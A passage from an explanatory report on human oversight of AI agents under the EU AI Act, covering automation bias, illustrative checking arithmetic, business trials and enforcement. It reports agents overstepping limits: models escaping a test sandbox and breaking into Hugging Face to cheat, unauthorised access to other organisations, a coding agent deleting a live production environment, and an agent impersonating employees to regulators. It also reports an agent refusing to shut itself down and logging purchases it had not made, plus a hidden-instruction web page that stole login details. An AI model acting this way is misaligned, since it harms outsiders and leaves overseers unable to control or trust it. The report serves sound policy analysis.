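Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of the bias, not a reduction in it. However, they argue that a provider can't comply merely by adding a paragraph to the manual, because Article 14 also says that oversight must be effective, so measures to raise awareness should actually work. In the coding study, the instructions warned participants that the automatic check was incomplete, but participants still left 43 of the 71 silent errors unresolved, which suggests that a notice may achieve little.

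The duty also falls on the provider, which has less influence over the problem than the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer sets the overseer's caseload, influences how tired she is and decides what happens to her if she slows things down. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must also take measures against automation bias, because Article 26 requires their overseers to have the necessary competence, training and support. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

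Enforcing the duty would be hard because awareness is a state of mind. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, since the overseer may have been careless or the case may have been difficult. Psychologists usually show that a bias exists by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions. Recreating a company's oversight as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

An authority would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises to select minority groups at a rate at least 80% of that for the best-performing group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who lets this pass may have deferred to the machine, or may have looked at the candidates and judged the process fair. EU discrimination law does not use the provider's 80%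 threshold as its test.

They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the company told its overseers and how quickly they made decisions. A log showing that an overseer spent four seconds on each applicant would probably be more persuasive than her own account of her awareness. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reaches a similar view from economic theory. He argues that Article 14 requires an ability to override, but a regulator can observe only procedures, such as an appointment or a training course. As evidence, he prefers a provider's promise to pay if the oversight fails. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, but regulators do face the problem he identifies.

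Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people interact with AI. The later draft standard moves toward this with a separate clause on testing for automation bias. A mandate could go further by requiring companies to insert known errors into the overseer's work and record how many she catches. An authority could check that figure without knowing her state of mind.

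### An illustrative day of checking

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose Tidewell, the shop from the earlier legal example, hires someone to check every action its agent takes. The agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and 1% of them are harmful, such as paying a fake invoice. The overseer spends 30 seconds on each action, catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

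Ten of the 1,000 actions are harmful, and the overseer catches six and misses four. She also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless actions, so only one in nine of her roughly 56 flags is a real problem. The checking takes 8.3 hours, a full working day without a break. Investigating each flag for five minutes would take another 4.6 hours.

Now the business grows and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day. Tidewell can check them all, check a random tenth, or have software pick the riskiest 1,000. The last column assumes that the software picks 80 of the 100 harmful actions.

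| | 1,000 actions, all checked | 10,000 actions, all checked | 10,000 actions, random 1,000 checked | 10,000 actions, riskiest 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 6 | 60 | 6 | 48 |
| Missed | 4 | 40 | 94 | 52 |
| Flags, including false ones | about 56 | 555 | about 56 | 94 |
| Hours of checking | 8.3 | 83.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Checking everything would take 11 people working eight-hour days. If Tidewell kept one overseer and had her see every action in 8.3 hours, she would have three seconds for each. Sorting actions by risk works far better than random checks, but it still misses more than half the harm. The shop would also depend on a second piece of software to decide what a human sees.

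Even these assumptions may be generous. A detection rate of 60% is near the top of the range in the studies of agents, where at least a third of the outputs were wrong. If only 1% of actions are harmful, the overseer sees 99 harmless actions for every harmful one, and the coding study suggests that even one success may make people less attentive. The participants who judged Magentic-UI's answers took around four minutes per answer. At that pace, checking 1,000 actions would take about 67 hours, although most stock orders are simpler than a research question.

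### What improves detection

Expertise is the most promising remedy. It helped the radiologists and the programmers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that a higher level of training had a strong protective effect in a simulation of breast cancer assessments, but the sample was only 20 trainee radiologists. Feedback may also help. The programmers resolved 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice could explain some of the gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers' training include cases the AI is known to have got wrong.

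In a University of Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants began with a test designed to detect unconscious bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

More time probably helps overseers catch errors, but the evidence is fairly weak. The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that difference may be the time it took to fix the error after finding it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the existing research on time pressure as inconclusive.

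Paying people to be more accurate has had little success so far. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. A larger or more attainable bonus might have worked, but it could not make people notice errors they don't understand.

In the same experiment, participants corrected the AI less often when doing so meant the extra work of supplying the right figure. Overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. Overseers will probably approve more payments if an agent's control panel lets them approve with one click but requires a written reason to refuse. Fear of the boss could also lead to more approvals, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that overriding the AI should not harm an overseer's career. The Platform Work Directive's protection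 of overseers against dismissal would serve that purpose.

A company could also hire overseers who are sceptical of AI. Beck and colleagues found that people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of harmful actions would together catch 84% if their mistakes were unrelated. In the Tidewell example, they would catch 8.4 harms out of ten instead of six, but would need twice the checking time and raise nearly twice as many false flags. The gain will usually be smaller because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. When 69% of people miss the same kind of error, as they did with the emissions definitions, a second person is likely to miss it too. The second reviewer should therefore have different expertise and decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

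Deciding first also helps a single overseer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they must give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone.

Another approach is to have people answer smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this as well as a form of help called "top-2" assistance. Top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but produced no clear gain on questions it had got wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered sub-questions.

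Like the two-person check on biometric matches, these designs suit only a business's most serious decisions, because a company would have little need for the agent if a person had to decide on every small purchase first.

### The moral crumple zone

If overseers miss many errors even when they try to catch them, blaming them for each one may be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation that had shaped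 them.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised its failure to guard against inattentive drivers. The driver was partly to blame, but people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and Uber had given her that job.

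A badly drafted accountable-human mandate could create many such jobs. Tidewell's overseer unknowingly approves four harmful actions on a normal day, and each approval is on record. The AI Act does not make her personally liable, but a mandate that put her name on a register and fined her for the agent's mistakes would punish her for oversight failures that the experiments predict. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly conclude that giving a person final approval is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility.

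Tidewell's owner, by contrast, chose the agent, gave it access to the bank account and can limit what it does or switch it off. She also decides how many people check its work. If she lets its workload grow to 10,000 actions a day and still pays for only one overseer, the extra harm results from her decision, and a mandate should hold her responsible for it.

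## What trials and incidents show about overseeing AI agents in business

The overseers in those experiments knew that checking the AI was their job. In the few real businesses that AI agents have run, hardly anyone had that job, and many of the mistakes were discovered when a colleague, a barista or a public official ran into them. These trials are the closest thing to testing agents that negotiate contracts and manage staff against Article 14(4), which lists the abilities an overseer must have.

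### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real money and businesses to run, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius found products, set prices and took orders from employees, while people made the deliveries and filled the shelves. Anthropic reported in June that Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly by selling tungsten cubes below cost to employees who talked it into discounts. Claudius had also offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

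Anthropic's December report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a shop that performed much better. Weeks at a loss became rare. Newer models probably helped, and so did routine changes such as showing Claudius what it had paid for each item and making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic still gave Claudius no means of paying, so it had to go to a human before every purchase.

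That safeguard covered payments but not promises. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash, a second agent that Anthropic had installed as chief executive, were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A colleague also stepped in when Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge against thieves. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

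Anthropic hoped that Seymour Cash, the AI agent supervising Claudius, would impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This makes the Act's requirement for human overseers look sensible, at least where the alternative is a copy of the system being supervised.

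Anthropic then handed the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. The agent ordered the stock and set the prices there too, and the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues write that the agent gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000, though the Journal's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. Because the reporters were trying to trick the agent, the loss is a better guide to what happens once customers discover that the agent is easy to manipulate than to an ordinary week.

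The companies behind the shop bore the losses in these trials and would also have had to answer for an illegal contract. Nobody had to track these companies down, because the customers worked in the same building.

### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders early on.

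Legal responsibility is clear here. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs itself employs the staff on guaranteed pay. The company says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

That arrangement mattered in August, when the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna sent warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

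So humans began the process, framed the question and made the final decision. This is probably the best oversight in any of the trials, because they knew the business and had the power to decide. But they took months to step in. An overseer can override a wrong order or a rude email, but a policy that the agent has stopped applying produces no output to override.

### The café in Stockholm

The trial most relevant to the AI Act is a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in the spring of 2026. Its agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini and later on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs signed the lease and told Mona to be friendly, run the café at a profit and work out the details itself. *The barista is human* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Mona then set up the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts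 with wholesalers. It manages the baristas over Slack and often messages them outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

Humans kept only a small role in running the café. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) mentions a woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby and looks after the till and the technical side, but she rarely comes in, because the point of the trial is for Mona to manage without her. By June, Mona's funds had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

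The table shows who discovered some of the mistakes in the trials. The café details come from Andon Labs' own account, as relayed by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) and software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026).

| Mistake | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal onion contract, Anthropic | An employee | Before the deal |
| $10-an-hour guard, Anthropic | An employee | During the pay negotiation |
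| Unenforced attendance policy, San Francisco | Andon Labs | After months of lateness |
| 120 eggs for a café without a stove, Stockholm | The baristas | After the order |
| Permit application with a sketch of a street Mona had never seen, Stockholm | The police | After the application |
| Emergency grocery delivery at 5 a.m., Stockholm | A barista on his day off | When he had to come in |

The people in charge of the trial made the discovery in only one of these cases. At Anthropic, colleagues who understood AI were following the chat, partly for fun, and an ordinary shop has no such audience. The baristas could complain, and Nextgov/FCW found that Mona usually decided small matters in their favor, but they worked under the system they were correcting. They displayed Mona's stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

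Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, PYMNTS reports. This is more worrying than the eggs, because an official reading those emails would have thought a human was handling the matter. If an accountable-human mandate required only a name on a form, an agent could enter the name of someone who knew nothing about it. The law would have to require the named person to confirm the appointment personally.

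Many Swedish services already require BankID, an electronic identity that a person confirms on their own device. The police service that handles outdoor seating permits did not, so the AI agent Mona could apply without a human. Requiring electronic identification for permits and company filings would bring a human into the process at little cost, unless that person gave their codes to the agent.

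Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. EU food law holds the food business operator responsible, meaning whoever controls the business, which can be a company. Andon Labs, or a subsidiary if it used one, would therefore be responsible for the sandwiches. It is harder to tell which person inside the company would be responsible.

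According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said at a Fortune conference in June that the café had passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. This is the only account of the inspection. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also lists the café in its incident monitor, but *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, states both that no direct harm has occurred and that the system directly led to labour rights violations. Neither source is good evidence of whether the café complied with the law.

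### What a handful of trials cannot show

Andon Labs took part in all of these trials, and both it and Anthropic benefit from the attention. Both have been fairly candid about failures, but they choose what to publish and have more reason to publish funny failures than tedious ones. The customers were also unusual, since some were trying to break the agent and others came to the café for the novelty.

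Neither the vending machine trial nor the Stockholm café had a similar human-run business for comparison. Petersson doesn't think "humans can do much better" with the vending machine, but the trial didn't test this. New cafés run by people often lose money too. Newer models have also come out since the early trials, so particular mistakes, such as forgetting last week's order, may already be less common.

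The trials provide even less evidence about rare disasters. They can be counted as four businesses (Anthropic's machines, the Journal's machines, the shop and the café), none of which has reported a serious injury. If each business had the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 53%. The absence of reported injuries is therefore compatible with almost any estimate of the risk.

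Above all, nobody has tested an AI-run business with an inattentive owner, which is the case a mandate is meant to address. Andon Labs pays its workers regardless of what the agent does, has engineers who can read the logs, and intervened when a problem had gone on too long. An owner like Tidewell's, who stopped paying attention on the first day, would have done none of this. The trials can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often it would happen under such an owner.

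### Agents in ordinary commercial use

Agents also cause trouble outside experiments. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) write in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage at AWS, the company's cloud business. After the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon blamed user error instead. It said that an engineer had broader access permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said that the outage affected only one service, used for tracking cloud spending, in one region.

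The two accounts are more compatible than the argument suggests. An agent carried out the deletion, and a human mistake about permissions allowed it to. Calling this user error does not help much with oversight, because deciding what an agent may access is one of an overseer's most important tasks. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests it saw the need for a human check before such an action.

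In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, wrote and published an attack on a volunteer because he had rejected its software contribution. The agent's operator later came forward but stayed anonymous, so the volunteer still had no named person to hold responsible.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also describe an attack in which someone hid instructions in a web page. When an agent visited the page for a user, it followed the instructions and sent the user's login details to an outside server, but to the user it appeared to be just browsing.

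Data on how often people review what agents do is scarce, and the best of it concerns programmers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving everything to watching and stepping in. That may be a reasonable way to supervise coding, because a programmer can usually restore earlier code. It is unclear whether shop owners would watch as closely.

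### Can an overseer follow the agent and stop it safely?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can monitor agents as Article 14(4) requires when the agents act at superhuman speed, pass work to one another, and reach decisions in ways nobody fully understands.

In the shops, a pattern of actions was harder for an overseer to spot than a single mistake, and speed was hardly a problem. Claudius discussed the onion contract in plain English in a company chat, so an overseer who was reading it and knew an obscure law could have caught the problem. Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, and each might have looked normal to someone approving them one at a time. Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, attributes the repeat orders to the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. When earlier orders dropped out of it,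 she says, Mona ordered again.

The objection about stopping is stronger. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a defined safe state to return to. A human can press stop without a list of triggers but must notice the problem first, and by then a payment may have left the bank. Correcting Mona's mistakes also made work for outsiders, because it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order.

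Even a well-timed stop can disrupt a business. If Andon Labs switched Mona off on a Friday evening, nobody would order Saturday's bread or tell the baristas when to come in. Nextgov/FCW reports that Mona once booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and a halt would have left that booking in place with nobody aware of it. A stop leaves a business in a safe state only if a person can take over at once, with the passwords and a list of outstanding commitments. Article 14 concerns the AI system and doesn't clearly require any of this, so a mandate would have to add it.

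The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists test an agent called Vendo that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg reports that one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. Vendo had good reason to refuse, since another journalist had just tried to fool it with a forged letter, and a shop shouldn't close because a customer asks it to. But if an owner could only ask the agent to stop, it could refuse the owner too. Vendo also recorded purchases it had not made, so an owner taking over could not have relied on its notes to find out what it had bought.

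A provider can satisfy Article 14(4) even when an agent takes irreversible actions. The article's list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider can build in a pause before such an action, as Anthropic did by not letting Claudius make payments. Queueing payments for an hour would give an overseer time to cancel them. Such pauses could be rare. In its February figures, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of agent activity as irreversible. At that rate, eight of Tidewell's 1,000 actions a day would be irreversible, although a shop that pays bills and dismisses staff would have more than a typical software project.

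### Oversight before the agent acts

If watching every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, the overseer can do more of the work beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the overseer first write a "normative agenda" listing the rules, limits and values the agent must follow, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a human. After the agent has acted, or when one of those conditions has stopped it, the overseer inspects the logs and the agent's reasons and revises the agenda for the next round.

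Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would remove the benefit of having the agent, while a monthly review of the totals would miss a breach of confidence. A human secretary would pick up much of what matters through training and conversation. They argue that an AI agent cannot reliably learn it that way, so the research leader has to write it down.

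At the café, an agenda could have capped the size of orders, banned messages to staff at night and required a human to approve anything addressed to a public authority. It would not have covered onion futures, because nobody would have anticipated them. Luna's attendance policy was a good rule, but it had no effect once the agent lost track of it. An agenda therefore needs to be kept where the agent can't lose track of it, and the person has to come back and inspect.

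Baum and colleagues consider their approach arguably compatible with Article 14. The article requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, so writing rules in advance would not be enough by itself. Baum and colleagues do not claim that it would be, and they treat the agenda as a way of deciding when someone must intervene.

They also conclude that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral argument, not a statement of law, but it fits an AI-run business well. By this argument, Tidewell's owner could not excuse herself by saying she never saw the order.

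### Rules that consider the sequence

An agenda also needs something to enforce it. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) want software outside the agent to check each proposed step against the agent's earlier steps. They treat a rule as a function that gives the probability that the proposed step would break the rule, based on which agent is acting, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes and the state of the organisation.

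An agent's earlier actions matter because steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful in sequence. Reading a customer database and sending an email are both normal, but an email to an outsider just after reading the database may be a leak. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes the leak less likely but doesn't prevent it. Removing the agent's access to email prevents the leak but also blocks every useful email. A rule that checks the sequence of actions can block only the emails sent to outsiders just after the agent reads the database.

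Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that rules can require when needed. Requiring it everywhere produces more requests than people can properly review. Approval can also come too late, because the violation may have happened before the request, or because someone may have led the agent to that point through a series of innocent-looking steps.

A rule could have held Mona's second order to the same supplier within a day until a person checked it, which would probably have prevented most of the ten orders. But such rules are easy to write after the event. Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual framework without experiments, so nobody yet knows how many harmful sequences the framework would catch or how many useful ones it would block.

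Willison proposes a simpler rule in which a human approves outbound actions that affect other people, because the suppliers and police officers who dealt with Mona's mistakes had never agreed to take part in an experiment. He is right that outsiders bear the consequences of such mistakes. But nearly everything a shop does affects someone outside it, so a workable version would require approval only for steps such as messages to authorities and new long-term contracts, and let the agent handle routine orders such as bread.

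### Records that can settle who was able to intervene

Rules and approvals will sometimes fail, and a court or authority will then need to know what happened, which a log may not be enough to establish. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether a human could have intervened. A record is enough to answer such a question only if some procedure can always get the right answer from the record alone. If a case where a human could have intervened and a case where nobody could would leave identical records, no analysis of the record can show which one occurred.

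Janssen argues that the record must classify events in terms the law uses, for example by marking a file as personal data. It must also show the relation the answer depends on, such as who had authority at that moment or where a piece of information came from. An ordinary log of Mona's emails might show a message to the city under a barista's name, but it could not show whether he had agreed without a record of who had authorised the message.

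The dispute over Kiro depends on the same kind of fact. A list of commands would show that the agent deleted the environment, but only a record of its permissions at the time and who granted them could show whether it exceeded its authority or used authority that somebody gave it by mistake.

Janssen does not think the wording of Article 12, the Act's logging rule, requires such detail. He relies more on Article 14, reasoning that a company can't prove effective oversight with a record that doesn't show whether anyone could have intervened. His criterion is a minimum, because a well-structured record can still be false or incomplete. He plans to compare how many questions panels of experts answer correctly using each of three kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

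For an AI-run business, the most useful log entry would be the time between the agent's proposal and its action, and the name of whoever had the power to stop it. If the log showed that an employee had three seconds to block a payment, an authority would have good reason to turn its attention to the owner who set up the business that way.

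## Enforcement of the AI Act: authorities, fines and civil liability

A log that shows an owner ignoring her agent is useful only if an authority or court can act on it. Under the AI Act, that authority will usually be national, although the Commission's AI Office now handles some cases. Nobody can enforce Articles 14 and 26 before December 2027, but the enforcers' powers, staff and first cases already give some idea of how much pressure they could put on an AI-run business.

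### Who supervises the agent, and who supervises the shop

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists their powers to monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties.

The AI Office has always had sole charge of general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gives it sole charge of an AI system when one company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. National authorities remain in charge of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and of certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

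The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. Whether it supervises Tidewell, the Portuguese shop from the earlier example, depends on where Tidewell gets its agent. In every case below, the AI Office supervises the underlying model.

| Tidewell's agent | Who supervises the agent's provider | Who supervises Tidewell as deployer |
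|---|---|---|
| A software firm's agent, built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| The model developer's own agent | AI Office | National authority |
| An agent Tidewell built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| An agent from a model developer that also owns Tidewell | AI Office | AI Office |

Suppose the hiring agent rejects nearly everyone over 50, and Tidewell rents it from the company that developed the model. The fault could be in the model, the agent or the shop's settings. The Portuguese authority can investigate Tidewell, but it has to ask the AI Office to investigate the provider. Under the new Article 75 in the European Union's text of the Omnibus, the authority must give reasons for its request and name the suspected infringement, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Gardhouse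 and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of responsibility and could delay intervention.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to hand over information, give access to the system and preserve documents. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can accept binding promises from a company instead of pursuing the case, or impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it complies. It must publish its decisions with the companies' names, and it can recover its costs from companies that broke the rules. These powers are strong against a company with offices in Europe but much weaker against one with only rented servers abroad, as the Clearview fines showed.

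### Authorities on paper and in practice

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026 the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list of single points of contact, the bodies that other authorities and the public are supposed to approach first.

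The position looked better by September, when *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Bulgaria and Iceland had still not settled their arrangements. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Cabas Arráiz also searched national laws and decrees and found authorities that the Commission's portals did not yet show. The March figure therefore probably understated progress.

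About two thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as data protection agencies and financial supervisors, while others, including Spain, concentrate it in one main body. Dividing the work helps in hiring or credit, because a regulator that already knows the field can judge the agent's decisions. But an AI-run shop's customer messages, shift plans and credit decisions could fall to three different regulators, none of which would be responsible for asking who runs the business.

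Neither count covers staff or budgets, so it is unclear how many of these authorities could examine an agent's logs. Gardhouse and colleagues say that supervising agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments struggle to provide. The AI Office has the same problem. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when its new powers began in August. The Omnibus calls for adequate resources for the AI Office, including permanent experts, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

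### The first investigations

The first test of these powers concerns agents that escaped from their developers. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

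Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the EU was investigating. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office asked them about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

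Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that it is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is Article 2(8), which in Osborne Clarke's marked-up law excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is debatable whether a laboratory test counts as real-world testing once the model escapes. The exclusion would also be little help to a company whose model was already on the market.

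In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the decision could be delayed until January. These would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. No authority appears to have fined anyone under the Act so far. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, so national figures should eventually become available.

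The investigations are a poor guide to how authorities would treat an AI-run shop. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's best-known companies, they disclosed documents themselves, and one of the victims was a prominent technology firm. A small shop whose agent cheats a few suppliers would attract none of this attention.

### Orders, complaints and explanations

For a small business, an order to stop using its agent could be a bigger threat than a fine. Article 79 applies when an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must check whether the system complies with the Act and, if it doesn't, order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market and must notify the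 Commission and the other member states.

A withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers. A recall can mean disabling it where companies already use it, which would close a shop that has no staff. But the owner could rent a different agent the next day, and the recall order might not cover the replacement.

Article 79 also has little effect on the simplest version of Tidewell, an agent that only orders stock and sets prices. Such an agent has to meet hardly any requirements, so the authority would struggle to find a breach. Another article lets authorities act against compliant systems that are still dangerous, but only if those systems are high-risk. Article 79, like Article 14, does not cover purely commercial harm such as unpaid bills.

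Article 83 covers formal failings, such as a missing CE mark, declaration of conformity, database registration, technical file or authorised representative. The authority doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous. It tells the provider to fix the problem and can restrict or recall the system if the provider does not. This is the easiest kind of breach to prove, because the authority only has to check whether the document exists. A mandate could use the same procedure for a missing accountable human, but the present list covers only providers' paperwork, not the deployer's overseer.

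Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. That includes companies, so a supplier or a competitor could report Tidewell. The Commission expects complaints to be essential to enforcement. The authority must take them into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision or compensation. A rejected job applicant would also find it hard to describe a breach of Article 26, since nobody has to tell her who oversaw the agent, or whether anyone did.

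Article 86 would help her somewhat more. It lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk Annex III system if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure. It formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has no practical effect before then.

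The article also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. If no human at a company takes part in the decision, the applicant may therefore have to rely on the GDPR instead. Under either law, an AI agent could write the explanation.

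### A maximum fine of €6,000

Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26, for example by assigning nobody to oversee its hiring agent, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, which compares the article before and after the Omnibus, shows that the Omnibus kept this rule and extended it to somewhat larger companies for this kind of breach.

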